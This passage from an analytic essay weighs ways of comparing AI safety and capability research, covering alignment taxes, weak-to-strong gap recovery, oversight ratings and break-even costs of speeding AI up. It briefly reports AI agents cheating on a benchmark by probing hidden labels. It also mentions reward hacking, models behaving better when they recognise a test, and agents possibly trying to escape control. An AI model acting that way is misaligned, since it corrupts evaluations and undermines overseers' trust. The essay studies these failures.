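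The powers are a modelling choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses two more cautious forms, one in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and one in which it can never exceed a ceiling. A rise in consumption from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the hazard by ten if ε is 1, but by only 1.5 if the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. One reader discussing Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was glad that someone had worked out the details but thought that such a simple model shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much. That seems right for the numerical results. Weights are needed whatever the exact formula, because any formula has to include how strongly each side affects the risk.

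### How much safety each level of capability needs

The weights may also change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* describes how much total investment in safety a technology needs at each level of capability. It measures both safety and capability in a common input, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio of the two.

Some safety problems need solving only once. Once builders know how to make fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost, so the required investment levels off. Other problems keep growing with the technology, as in computer security, where every new feature gives attackers another way in. Most technologies have both kinds of problem. The required investment probably starts low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, then peaks while people are working out how to make it safe. After that it settles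 at the cost of the known precautions.

Here is an invented example:

| Total capability investment | Total safety investment needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

To get from the first level to the second, the world has to add 499 units of safety for 900 of capability, or about 0.55 units of safety per unit of capability. Getting from the second level to the third takes only about 0.06. A project that adds 0.2 units of safety per unit of capability would therefore leave the world further behind during the first step but help it during the second. Aschenbrenner's formula can't produce this pattern because its exponents are fixed. When ε is larger than β, the required tax rises forever.

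A follow-up to the post includes a guess that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems have few ways to threaten everyone, while researchers will probably have learned to align much stronger ones by the time they exist. The peak may also come when AI has automated capability research but not yet safety research.

If so, losing a week near the peak is far worse than losing one now, so an assessor should ask which weeks a project removes. A training trick useful only for today's models may bring the dangerous period forward without shortening it, whereas a method that speeds up AI research could shorten the period when safety researchers most need time. Safety also comes in degrees, so the post suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk people might accept. For AI, those curves could lie far apart because nobody knows how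 hard the problem is.

### Reporting a break-even cost per week

Risk and time are the right things to estimate, because a funder who knew both would hardly need papers or test scores. But the inputs are subjective, and a hopeful researcher can easily skew them toward the answer they want. Raising each of the four safety figures for the project on mistakes by half would multiply r by five, and none of the new figures would look dishonest. A commenter on the serial-time model made a similar complaint about estimating relative progress, arguing that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like and will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

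It would help if people with no stake in the project made the estimates and decided how bad a lost week is before seeing the project. They could also compare several possible projects before anyone becomes attached to one. The post on dual-useness predicts that researchers who have many ideas and drop them easily will find projects with much better ratios than researchers committed to one big idea.

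The assessor can also report a break-even point instead of a single verdict. Dividing r by t gives how bad losing a week would have to be, as a share of the hazard, to cancel the project's benefit. The project on mistakes cuts the hazard by 0.5 percent and brings AI forward by half a week, so it breaks even if losing a week is as bad as a 1 percent increase in the hazard. Readers can compare this figure with their own view of how bad losing a week is.

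| Basis for the cost of a lost week | Hazard added per week | Is the project worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Gan, 12-month pause | About 2% | No |
| Greenblatt, average over ten years | About 0.6% | Yes |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, ten-year leap | Slightly below zero | Yes |

The range belongs in the report too. If r lies between 0.1 and 2 percent and t between 0.1 and 2 weeks, the break-even cost lies between 0.05 and 20 percent per week. Both positive figures in the table fall inside that range, so a reader who accepts either of them can't use this estimate to decide whether to fund the project.

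For a reader who accepts 2 percent per week, the project would need to be twice as good for safety or lose half as much time to break even. If the team could share the method only with developers' safety staff, and so cut the loss from half a week to a fifth of a week, the break-even rate would rise to 2.5 percent per week and the project would pass even by Gan's figure. Sharing it that way might also make other developers less likely to use it, so the assessor would have to estimate r again.

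## Whether alignment and capability can share one scale

Estimates of risk put safety and capability in one unit, but they depend on guesses about the future. A scale based on things people can measure today would be much more useful. Arguments over whether such a scale is possible often confuse three claims. The strongest is that alignment and capability can be measured directly in a common unit, as the height and width of a door can both be measured in metres. A weaker claim is that there is an exchange rate between them, just as bread and soap can both have prices without having much else in common. The weakest is that people can rank projects, even if nobody knows how much better one is than another.

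In her *Introduction* to a philosophy collection on choosing between very different goods, Ruth Chang (1997) calls two things incommensurable if no common scale of units can measure them precisely, and incomparable if nobody can compare them at all. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since one option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". Some philosophers use the two words interchangeably, as Andersson and Hsieh (2025) point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone who calls alignment and capability incommensurable may therefore mean only that they share no unit, or that nobody can compare them at all.

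Chang also argues that every comparison needs a covering value, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but it isn't better in the abstract. If a training method makes a model both safer and more capable, both changes count in its favor when the covering value is product quality. When the covering value is a lower chance of catastrophe, the extra capability may count against it. Developers usually have product quality in mind, while funders who worry about side effects are thinking of catastrophe, so a measurement that pleases developers can worry those funders.

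### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the tax as what developers give up, such as time, computing power or performance, when they make sure that a system is aligned instead of building an unaligned alternative. Many researchers also call this a safety tax, although *Safety tax functions* uses that term for a ratio of investments.

The alignment tax looks like a common unit because it measures how much capability a system gives up to be safe. If a safe assistant needs 120 units of computing power to do what an unsafe one does with 100, the tax is 20 percent. A new method that lowers the 120 to 110 halves the tax, which is safety progress measured in computing power. But the comparison works only if both versions of the safe assistant meet the same safety standard, which somebody has to choose. The tax also doesn't measure how much harm the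 safety prevents, which can differ greatly between situations where the tax is the same.

Researchers disagree about the size of the tax, and even about its sign. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made models already trained to reason less accurate on three reasoning tests. Of the two sets of safety data it compares, the one that made the models safer also reduced their accuracy more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax have measured different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's training data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts as part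 of the tax the difficulty of putting a method into practice, which test scores don't measure.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a system more capable, and gives the example of GPT-4, which was both more useful and better aligned after its alignment training than before. Whether alignment training seems to help or hurt capability can depend on the measure. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse on reading tests, but the contractors who rated their answers liked them.

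One of several objections from readers of the post was that alignment training still carries a tax if the same money could have bought more capability elsewhere. If alignment training adds 3 points to a capability score and ordinary training at the same price would have added 5 (both invented figures), the tax is −3 compared with the old model and +2 compared with the model that ordinary training would have produced.

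Another reader pointed out, and the reply accepted, that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while the nearest safe form of transformative AI remained harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. The extra difficulty of building the safe form is the disadvantage that matters most for avoiding a catastrophe, and it can't be determined from a chatbot's test scores.

Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid losses, but it gives a method that raises reasoning by 10 points the same tax as one that leaves it unchanged. A project ratio with this tax as its denominator would therefore leave out the capability gain.

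An average across tasks can also mislead. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests that most of the safety benefit may come from using expensive, specialised agents on the tasks that could end in catastrophe, which are less than 1 percent of the total. If a safe agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one (an invented figure), using it for every task raises the total cost by 1,900 percent, while using it for one task in 200 raises it by 9.5 percent.

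A low alignment tax matters mainly because developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that sacrifice little usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when this reasoning fails. The reasoning holds for a developer that picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost, since that developer will become safer as measures sacrifice less. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will adopt whatever satisfies them, which may have little to do with risk.

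### The share of a gap closed

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could train AI systems much smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model, the supervisor, label training examples for a large one, the student. They also trained a copy of the student on the correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling. Then

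performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The result is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. It recovered much less when it had to learn to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of prediction used as the reward for training InstructGPT.

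This score has since risen fast. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. If the score were a unit of alignment progress, the field would have quadrupled its progress in less than a week.

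The agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. A third test, with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also cheated. For instance, they worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible labels for an example and checking which one raised the score.

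Even when measured accurately, the fraction of the gap recovered doesn't show how large the gap is. Suppose a supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 76, which recovers 0.8 of the gap. With the same supervisor and a more capable student, the ceiling is 95 and the student reaches 88. This also recovers 0.8 of the gap, but the student now falls 7 points short of the ceiling instead of 4.

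A more serious problem is that the ceiling requires correct answers, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge nobody will have for superhuman work that people can't evaluate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for simple, linear models. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data and identical labels from all the supervisors. A student trained by a given supervisor ends up with a larger error than the supervisor in one world and a smaller error in the other. More unlabelled data can't show which world is real. Correct answers can, and often not many are needed, but somebody still has to be able to supply them.

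Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) apply a similar fraction to safety tests in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If a model scores 40 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results.

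Chen and colleagues avoid setting an exchange rate between safety and capability by treating capability as pass or fail. They reject any method that significantly lowers a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, however much safer it makes the model. This protects the developer's product but, like the definition in *SAVeR²*, it ignores capability gains. A method that doubled a model's mathematical ability would pass, and the results wouldn't show the gain.

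### Shared ratings and chances of catastrophe

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) rate overseers and the AI systems they oversee on one scale, like chess players, and use the difference to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed. Under the usual chess formula, a 400-point lead gives a player about a 91 percent chance of winning, and that chance stays the same if both players gain 100 points. Because both ratings use the same unit, an assessor could compare their gains directly to see whether oversight was keeping up.

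An overseer's rating measures its skill at catching misbehaviour, which is a capability. It doesn't show whether the system it oversees is inclined to misbehave. Even a high success rate can be too low, since an overseer that catches 91 percent of attempts has only about a 15 percent chance of catching twenty in a row.

Someone whose only concern is catastrophe can measure both safety and usefulness by the probability of avoiding one. Redwood Research suggests defining safety as the chance that a developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. If the two are independent, an assessor can multiply them to get the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe, without having to choose an exchange rate between safety and usefulness. Suppose a cautious release scores 95 percent on safety and 80 percent on usefulness,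 and a faster one scores 90 and 86 percent. The chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe is 76 percent with the cautious release and about 77 percent with the faster one.

The assessment is harder if usefulness means how fast the developer makes progress, because the assessor then needs a whole model of how speed affects risk, as Redwood Research notes. Although probability is the best candidate for a common scale, it has the weakest connection to anything people can observe, and no test can measure the 80 or the 86 percent.

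### The case against any common scale

A fixed safety score loses its meaning as AI becomes more capable. An assistant that follows a harmful instruction once in 10,000 requests may be tolerable if it only drafts emails, but the same rate would be alarming in an agent that runs a biology laboratory. *Safety tax functions* adds that neither safety nor capability is a single number. If a different kind of AI becomes dominant, some of the earlier investment may no longer be relevant.

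A total can also hide an unsolved part. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap on three safety tests and none of it on a fourth. The ordinary average is 60 percent. Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four fractions, and here it is zero. Zero is the better summary if any one kind of failure could be fatal, but it is much too harsh if the fourth failure is a minor nuisance. Improving one part can also make another worse. For instance, training a model to be consistent can reinforce its existing bad tendencies.

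Tests may also fail to reveal the worst failures before they happen. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Rare failures are hard to find even with a test. A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3 percent of the time, or 3,000 times in a million tasks. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the true figure could be higher. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though it reports a large gain on ten measured failures.

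The difficulty of measuring alignment would matter less if capability were equally hard to measure. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith compares tasks where the aim is to raise a number, research that people can judge like ordinary science, and conceptual research that they can judge mostly by thinking about it. Plenty of alignment research is of the second kind, but some is conceptual, and a common scale built from whatever is easy to measure would leave out most of the conceptual work.

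One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that alignment isn't a trait of a model and that people should look at what AI does to society instead. The reader's example was that it is easier to use human feedback to train more persuasive spambots than to train a program that removes them. The reply was that the behaviour of individual models still matters, since training is a large part of why they refuse to explain how to make anthrax. Both points seem right, but the spambot example is a good reason not to treat a model's score as a measure of how well the world is handling alignment.

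### Testing the replies

Anyone who wants to keep a safety score can index it to capability by dividing the safety achieved by the safety needed at each capability level. In this invented example, the safety achieved quadruples, but the ratio still falls because the safety needed grows faster.

| Capability level | Safety needed | Safety achieved | Share of the need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 200% |
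| 2 | 30 | 40 | 133% |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 89% |

The index resolves the complaint about fixed scores only if somebody knows the second column, which lists what each level requires. People can learn the requirements for levels 1 and 2 by studying systems at those levels. If nobody has built a system at level 3, the requirement there might be anywhere from 40 to 200, so the share met might be anywhere from 200 percent down to 40 percent. An index is therefore most reliable for systems that already exist, although funders mostly need it for the next ones.

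Rules based on fractions don't need a common unit, but they don't account for parts of the safety work that remain unsolved. In the earlier example of serial work, a project completed 90 percent of the safety work and used only 8 percent of the time before AGI, but the slowest part still finished a year too late.

If the assessor applied the rule to the slowest part alone, the project would fail. That would be unfair if the researchers it freed could move to the slowest part and speed it up. So the fractions can be used without a unit, but the assessor has to know which part is holding up the rest and whether people can switch to it.

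The last reply is that a project which is better on both safety and capability can be ranked above another without an exchange rate between the two. Suppose project A adds 8 units of safety and 2 of capability, B adds 5 and 3, and C adds 10 and 6, and the two kinds of unit can't be converted into each other. Someone who wants more safety and less added capability would prefer A to B. They can't rank A against C without an exchange rate, because C adds more of both. Nor can they rank A against doing nothing, which adds neither. Ranking without an exchange rate can therefore show that A is a better use of money than B, but not that A is worth doing.

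A rough exchange rate is enough to choose between the options. A beats C if a unit of capability does more harm than half a unit of safety does good, and it beats doing nothing if that harm is less than the good done by 4 units of safety. Two funders with exchange rates of 0.6 and 3.5 would both choose A, even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

Sometimes the range of plausible rates is too wide even for that. If nobody can narrow the rate further than 0.2 to 2, neither A nor C is clearly better, and raising C's safety from 10 to 10.1 units wouldn't settle it. Andersson and Hsieh discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Joseph Raz, about choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because slightly improving the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one. Chang calls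 such options "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others attribute the puzzle to vague language or missing knowledge. On any of these views, publishing a single break-even ratio for A and C would suggest more precision than anyone has.

### What would validate an exchange rate

| Candidate | Common unit? | Exchange rate? | Ranking without an exchange rate? |
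|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | Yes for costs, at one fixed safety standard | Gives the price of safety but not its worth | Yes, if one method meets the same standard for less and has no larger side effect |
| Share of a gap closed | No | No | Yes, on the same models and tests, if the side effect is no larger |
| Shared ratings | Yes, for oversight only | Yes, for the chance that oversight succeeds | Yes, for oversight only |
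| Probability of catastrophe | Yes | Yes, but only as good as the estimates | Not needed |

A credible exchange rate would have to predict something its inventors hadn't already seen. Suppose data on past models suggest that a 10-point gain on a safety test offsets one doubling of the time horizon. A new model with both changes should then cause serious incidents about as often as the model it replaces. If incidents rise from 3 to 6 per million tasks, 10 points weren't enough. A rate that held for several generations of models, at more than one company and with a different safety test, would deserve some trust. Chen and colleagues propose a similar use of past models, in which a forecaster learns to predict each generation's failures from what people knew about the previous one.

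Researchers could also build models with hidden flaws of known severity and give them to testers who don't know which models are flawed. If the safety scores didn't fall as the flaws got worse, no exchange rate based on them could be right. Neither check covers the failures that matter most, because the incidents available for calibration are small. A rate that correctly predicts how often agents delete the wrong files may be badly wrong about how often they would try to escape human control.

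## Judging three projects under different measures

Suppose a company can fund any of three projects. All the figures for them are invented.

Project A develops a method for training models on people's preferences, like the one used for InstructGPT. Project B builds an interpretability tool for examining how models work internally. Project C is engineering work on a product team. Most of that work makes an AI agent faster and better at its tasks, and a small part goes into a monitor that blocks dangerous actions.

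| | A: preference training | B: interpretability tool | C: product engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research (units) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability research (units) | 1 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Safety-to-capability ratio | 3 | 20 | 0.067 |
| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Powerful AI arrives sooner by (weeks) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

### People or papers

If the world has 600 safety researchers and 30,000 capability researchers (an assumed figure), the break-even ratio under the world-average rule is 0.02. All three projects pass, including C, even though 15/16 of its work is on capability.

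Now suppose the company counts papers instead of people, and each project has the same mix of safety and capability in papers as in people. The 2026 conference papers give a break-even ratio of 0.091 if every paper outside the safety class counts as capability research. A and B still pass, but C fails, even though its work is the same. Safety has a larger share of conference papers than of people, probably in part because many people who build AI products never publish.

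This also makes the assumption about C's mix doubtful. If C's one safety engineer writes 2 papers and the other fifteen engineers write 10 between them, C's ratio in papers is 0.2, and C passes again.

C's result also depends on the year. C passes whenever fewer than one in sixteen papers (6.25 percent) are about safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the source of the 2026 figure, puts the share at 6.1 percent in 2025, so C would have passed that year.

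C narrowly fails under another count for 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers from ten conferences and found 1,282 safety papers among 20,160, or 6.4 percent, which makes the break-even ratio 0.068. C would fail under the earlier count if 22 more of its papers were classified as safety, and would pass under Silva's if 23 fewer were. Errors of that size are quite possible. Silva's project compared its labels with another model's on a sample of papers, and where the two differed, a human reviewer agreed with the original label only 73 percent of the time.

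The ratios also depend on the definition of safety. Silva deliberately uses a narrow one, close to that of the leading AI companies, and criticises it for leaving out harm to Black people. It classes research on discrimination as ethics. If C's unit of safety work were stopping a hiring tool from discriminating, C's ratio would be zero under this definition. Counting ethics papers as safety would return C's ratio to 0.067 but raise the world's to 0.14, so C would fail under either definition.

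Judging A or B by the world-average rule doesn't require settling these questions, because their ratios of 3 and 20 are far above 0.25, the highest estimate of the world's ratio.

### The work that remains

The example from Gooen and Shovelain has 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capability research left, so the break-even ratio is 10 and only project B passes. Project A fails because it completes 0.15 percent of the remaining safety research but 0.5 percent of the remaining capability research.

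A's result reverses because the rule has changed. A does more safety research per unit of capability research than the world does now, but less than the world would need to do from here on. To break even on its one unit of capability research, A would need 10 units of safety research. It has 3, so it falls 7 short. B needs 1 unit and has 2, which leaves a surplus of 1. It would therefore take seven projects like B to make up for one A, and 149 to make up for one C.

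B passes, but its ratio may not be good enough for a whole research programme, such as the venture in Gooen and Shovelain's second model. If the venture does nearly all the world's safety research and leaks nothing, it must produce ten times as much safety research as the rest of the world produces capability research. If it leaks capability research at B's ratio, it must produce twenty times as much. At A's ratio, no amount is enough, because each extra unit of safety research leaks a third of a unit of capability research, which raises the safety research required by 3.3 units.

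B would fail if fewer than 100 units of capability research remained instead of 200, because the break-even ratio would then be above 20.

### The cost of a lost week

For the net-effect rule, suppose that a lost week costs either 0.01 or 0.03 percentage points of risk.

A comment on *A note about differential technological development*, the post that proposed the serial-time model, gives one way to arrive at such numbers. The commenter cared about the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it was worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. If the period lasts two years, cutting it by a week loses about 0.007 to 0.014 percentage points. If it lasts eight months, cutting it by a week loses about 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This calculation works only for projects that bring the end of the period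 forward more than the beginning. Someone else in the discussion expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

At an exchange rate of 0.01 points per week, A gains 0.020 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 points, and all three projects help. At 0.03 points per week, A and C do harm. This time only the exchange rate changes, while the quantities and the rule stay the same.

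| Test | A | B | C | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average, people (break-even 0.02) | Pass | Pass | Pass | |
| World average, papers (break-even 0.091) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Quantity |
| Remaining work (break-even 10) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Rule |
| Net effect at 0.01 points per week | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.006 | Rule |
| Net effect at 0.03 points per week | −0.010 | +0.002 | −0.002 | Exchange rate |
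| Break-even cost (points per week) | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.025 | |

The last row divides each project's reduction in risk by the weeks it takes. By this ratio, B is best, followed by C and then A. By net gain at 0.01 points per week, the order is reversed.

B cuts risk more for each week lost, but it is a much smaller project. Ten projects like B would together delay the company by one week, the same as A, and cut risk by 0.050 points instead of 0.020. But if there is only one B and the company has to choose between A and B, it should choose A under the lower estimate of the harm from a week's delay.

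With these figures, the order by net gain is A, C, B when the deduction is below about 0.017 points per week, and B, C, A when it is above that. At the switching point, each project has a net gain of about 0.003 points. All three projects switch at the same point only by a coincidence of the invented numbers, but any large project with a worse ratio than a smaller one will lose its lead once the deduction is high enough.

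Many people would put the harm from a lost week much higher. Gan's milder scenario implies 0.29 points, and Greenblatt's estimates work out at 0.13. All three projects do net harm at either figure, so even B's approval depends on a lost week doing fairly little harm. Whatever the figure, anyone who approves A or C under the net-effect rule should also approve B, because B can tolerate the most harm per lost week before its net effect turns negative.

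### Why A costs the most time

A does one-fifteenth as much capability research as C but brings powerful AI forward two and a half times as much. Per unit of capability research, A brings it forward by a week and C by about a fortieth of a week.

A unit of research measures the work put into a project, but the project's effect on timing depends on how others use the result. C's engineers mostly adapt one company's model to one product, so other developers can't use much of their work. A training method can spread to the whole industry. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on training with human feedback (RLHF) in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when the method was already standard practice. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* calls technologies like this "dual-use", meaning that they are important prerequisites for both good and bad later technologies. A count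 of A's own papers or staff would include none of the later work by others.

The serial-time argument may also apply to capability research. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that if building AGI also requires steps that must be done in order, only progress on those steps brings it much closer. C's fifteen units could then save very little time if other people could do the same work while waiting for something else, and A's single unit could save a lot if it supplied what they were waiting for.

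It is debatable whether a method like A brings powerful AI forward by a week. Christiano guesses in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that several years' work on RLHF and early language models may have brought it forward by "a few days", partly because other people would have taken up RLHF as it became more valuable. A critic replied that in the roughly year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capability set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

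For A, this disagreement matters more than the paper counts. At 0.03 points per week, A helps if it brings AI forward by less than about 4.7 days. A would probably pass under Christiano's guess, but it would fail under an estimate of several weeks, even at 0.01 points per week.

Estimates of lost time should also be plausible when added together. In the same discussion, the critic's opponent objected that if every important event received as much credit as the critic gave ChatGPT, the combined effects would far exceed the growth in AI investment being explained. If a company thinks that A brings powerful AI forward by a week, it can ask how many equally influential projects the industry completes in a year. Two hundred of them would bring powerful AI forward by nearly four years, which is hard to believe, so either there are fewer such projects or the estimate of a week is too high.

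The harm from losing a week also depends on the date. Christiano thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were working to reduce the risk. By that reasoning, losing a week in 2026 does more harm because many more people are working on safety, so a company shouldn't reuse an old estimate.

### A reporting standard

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found that 90 percent of the alignment papers it examined discussed their limitations or the remaining risks, but that the papers rarely set out their uncertainty in a structured way. Safety-to-capability ratios need that structure, because readers can't learn from a warning that "classification is imperfect" that 22 papers could reverse the result for C, or that A would pass even if the count were several times too low.

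Anyone who publishes a verdict on a project should state:

1. the decision rule;
2. the quantity on each side, such as people, papers or risk, and what counts as safety;
3. the scale, including its unit, its zero and whether it is logarithmic;
4. the baseline, with its source and date;
5. the break-even value, and how far each doubtful input would have to move to reverse the verdict;
6. which verdicts hold under every reasonable choice, and which don't.

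A report on C could do this in a few lines. C's ratio is 0.067. It fails the world-average rule if the break-even ratio is 0.091, which comes from an unweighted count of 2026 conference papers that treats every non-safety paper as capability research. It would pass if safety's share of papers were below 6.25 percent, and it passes with an assumed headcount ratio of 0.02. C also fails the remaining-work rule, where the break-even ratio is 10, and would pass only if that ratio were below 0.067. It passes the net-effect rule if a lost week costs less than 0.025 percentage points of risk. The company should say that whether C is good or bad depends on which of these reasonable choices it makes.

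The report could say that A passes the world-average rule on every baseline in use, but that its net effect depends on whether the time lost is days or weeks. B passes every test in the table, but would fail if losing a week does more than 0.050 points of harm or if AGI is much closer than the example assumes.

The data behind the baseline should be public too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* publishes its code, its instructions to the language model and the model's reasoning for each safety paper. A reader who thinks some of the alignment-training papers are capability research can reclassify them, recalculate the break-even ratio and see whether C passes.
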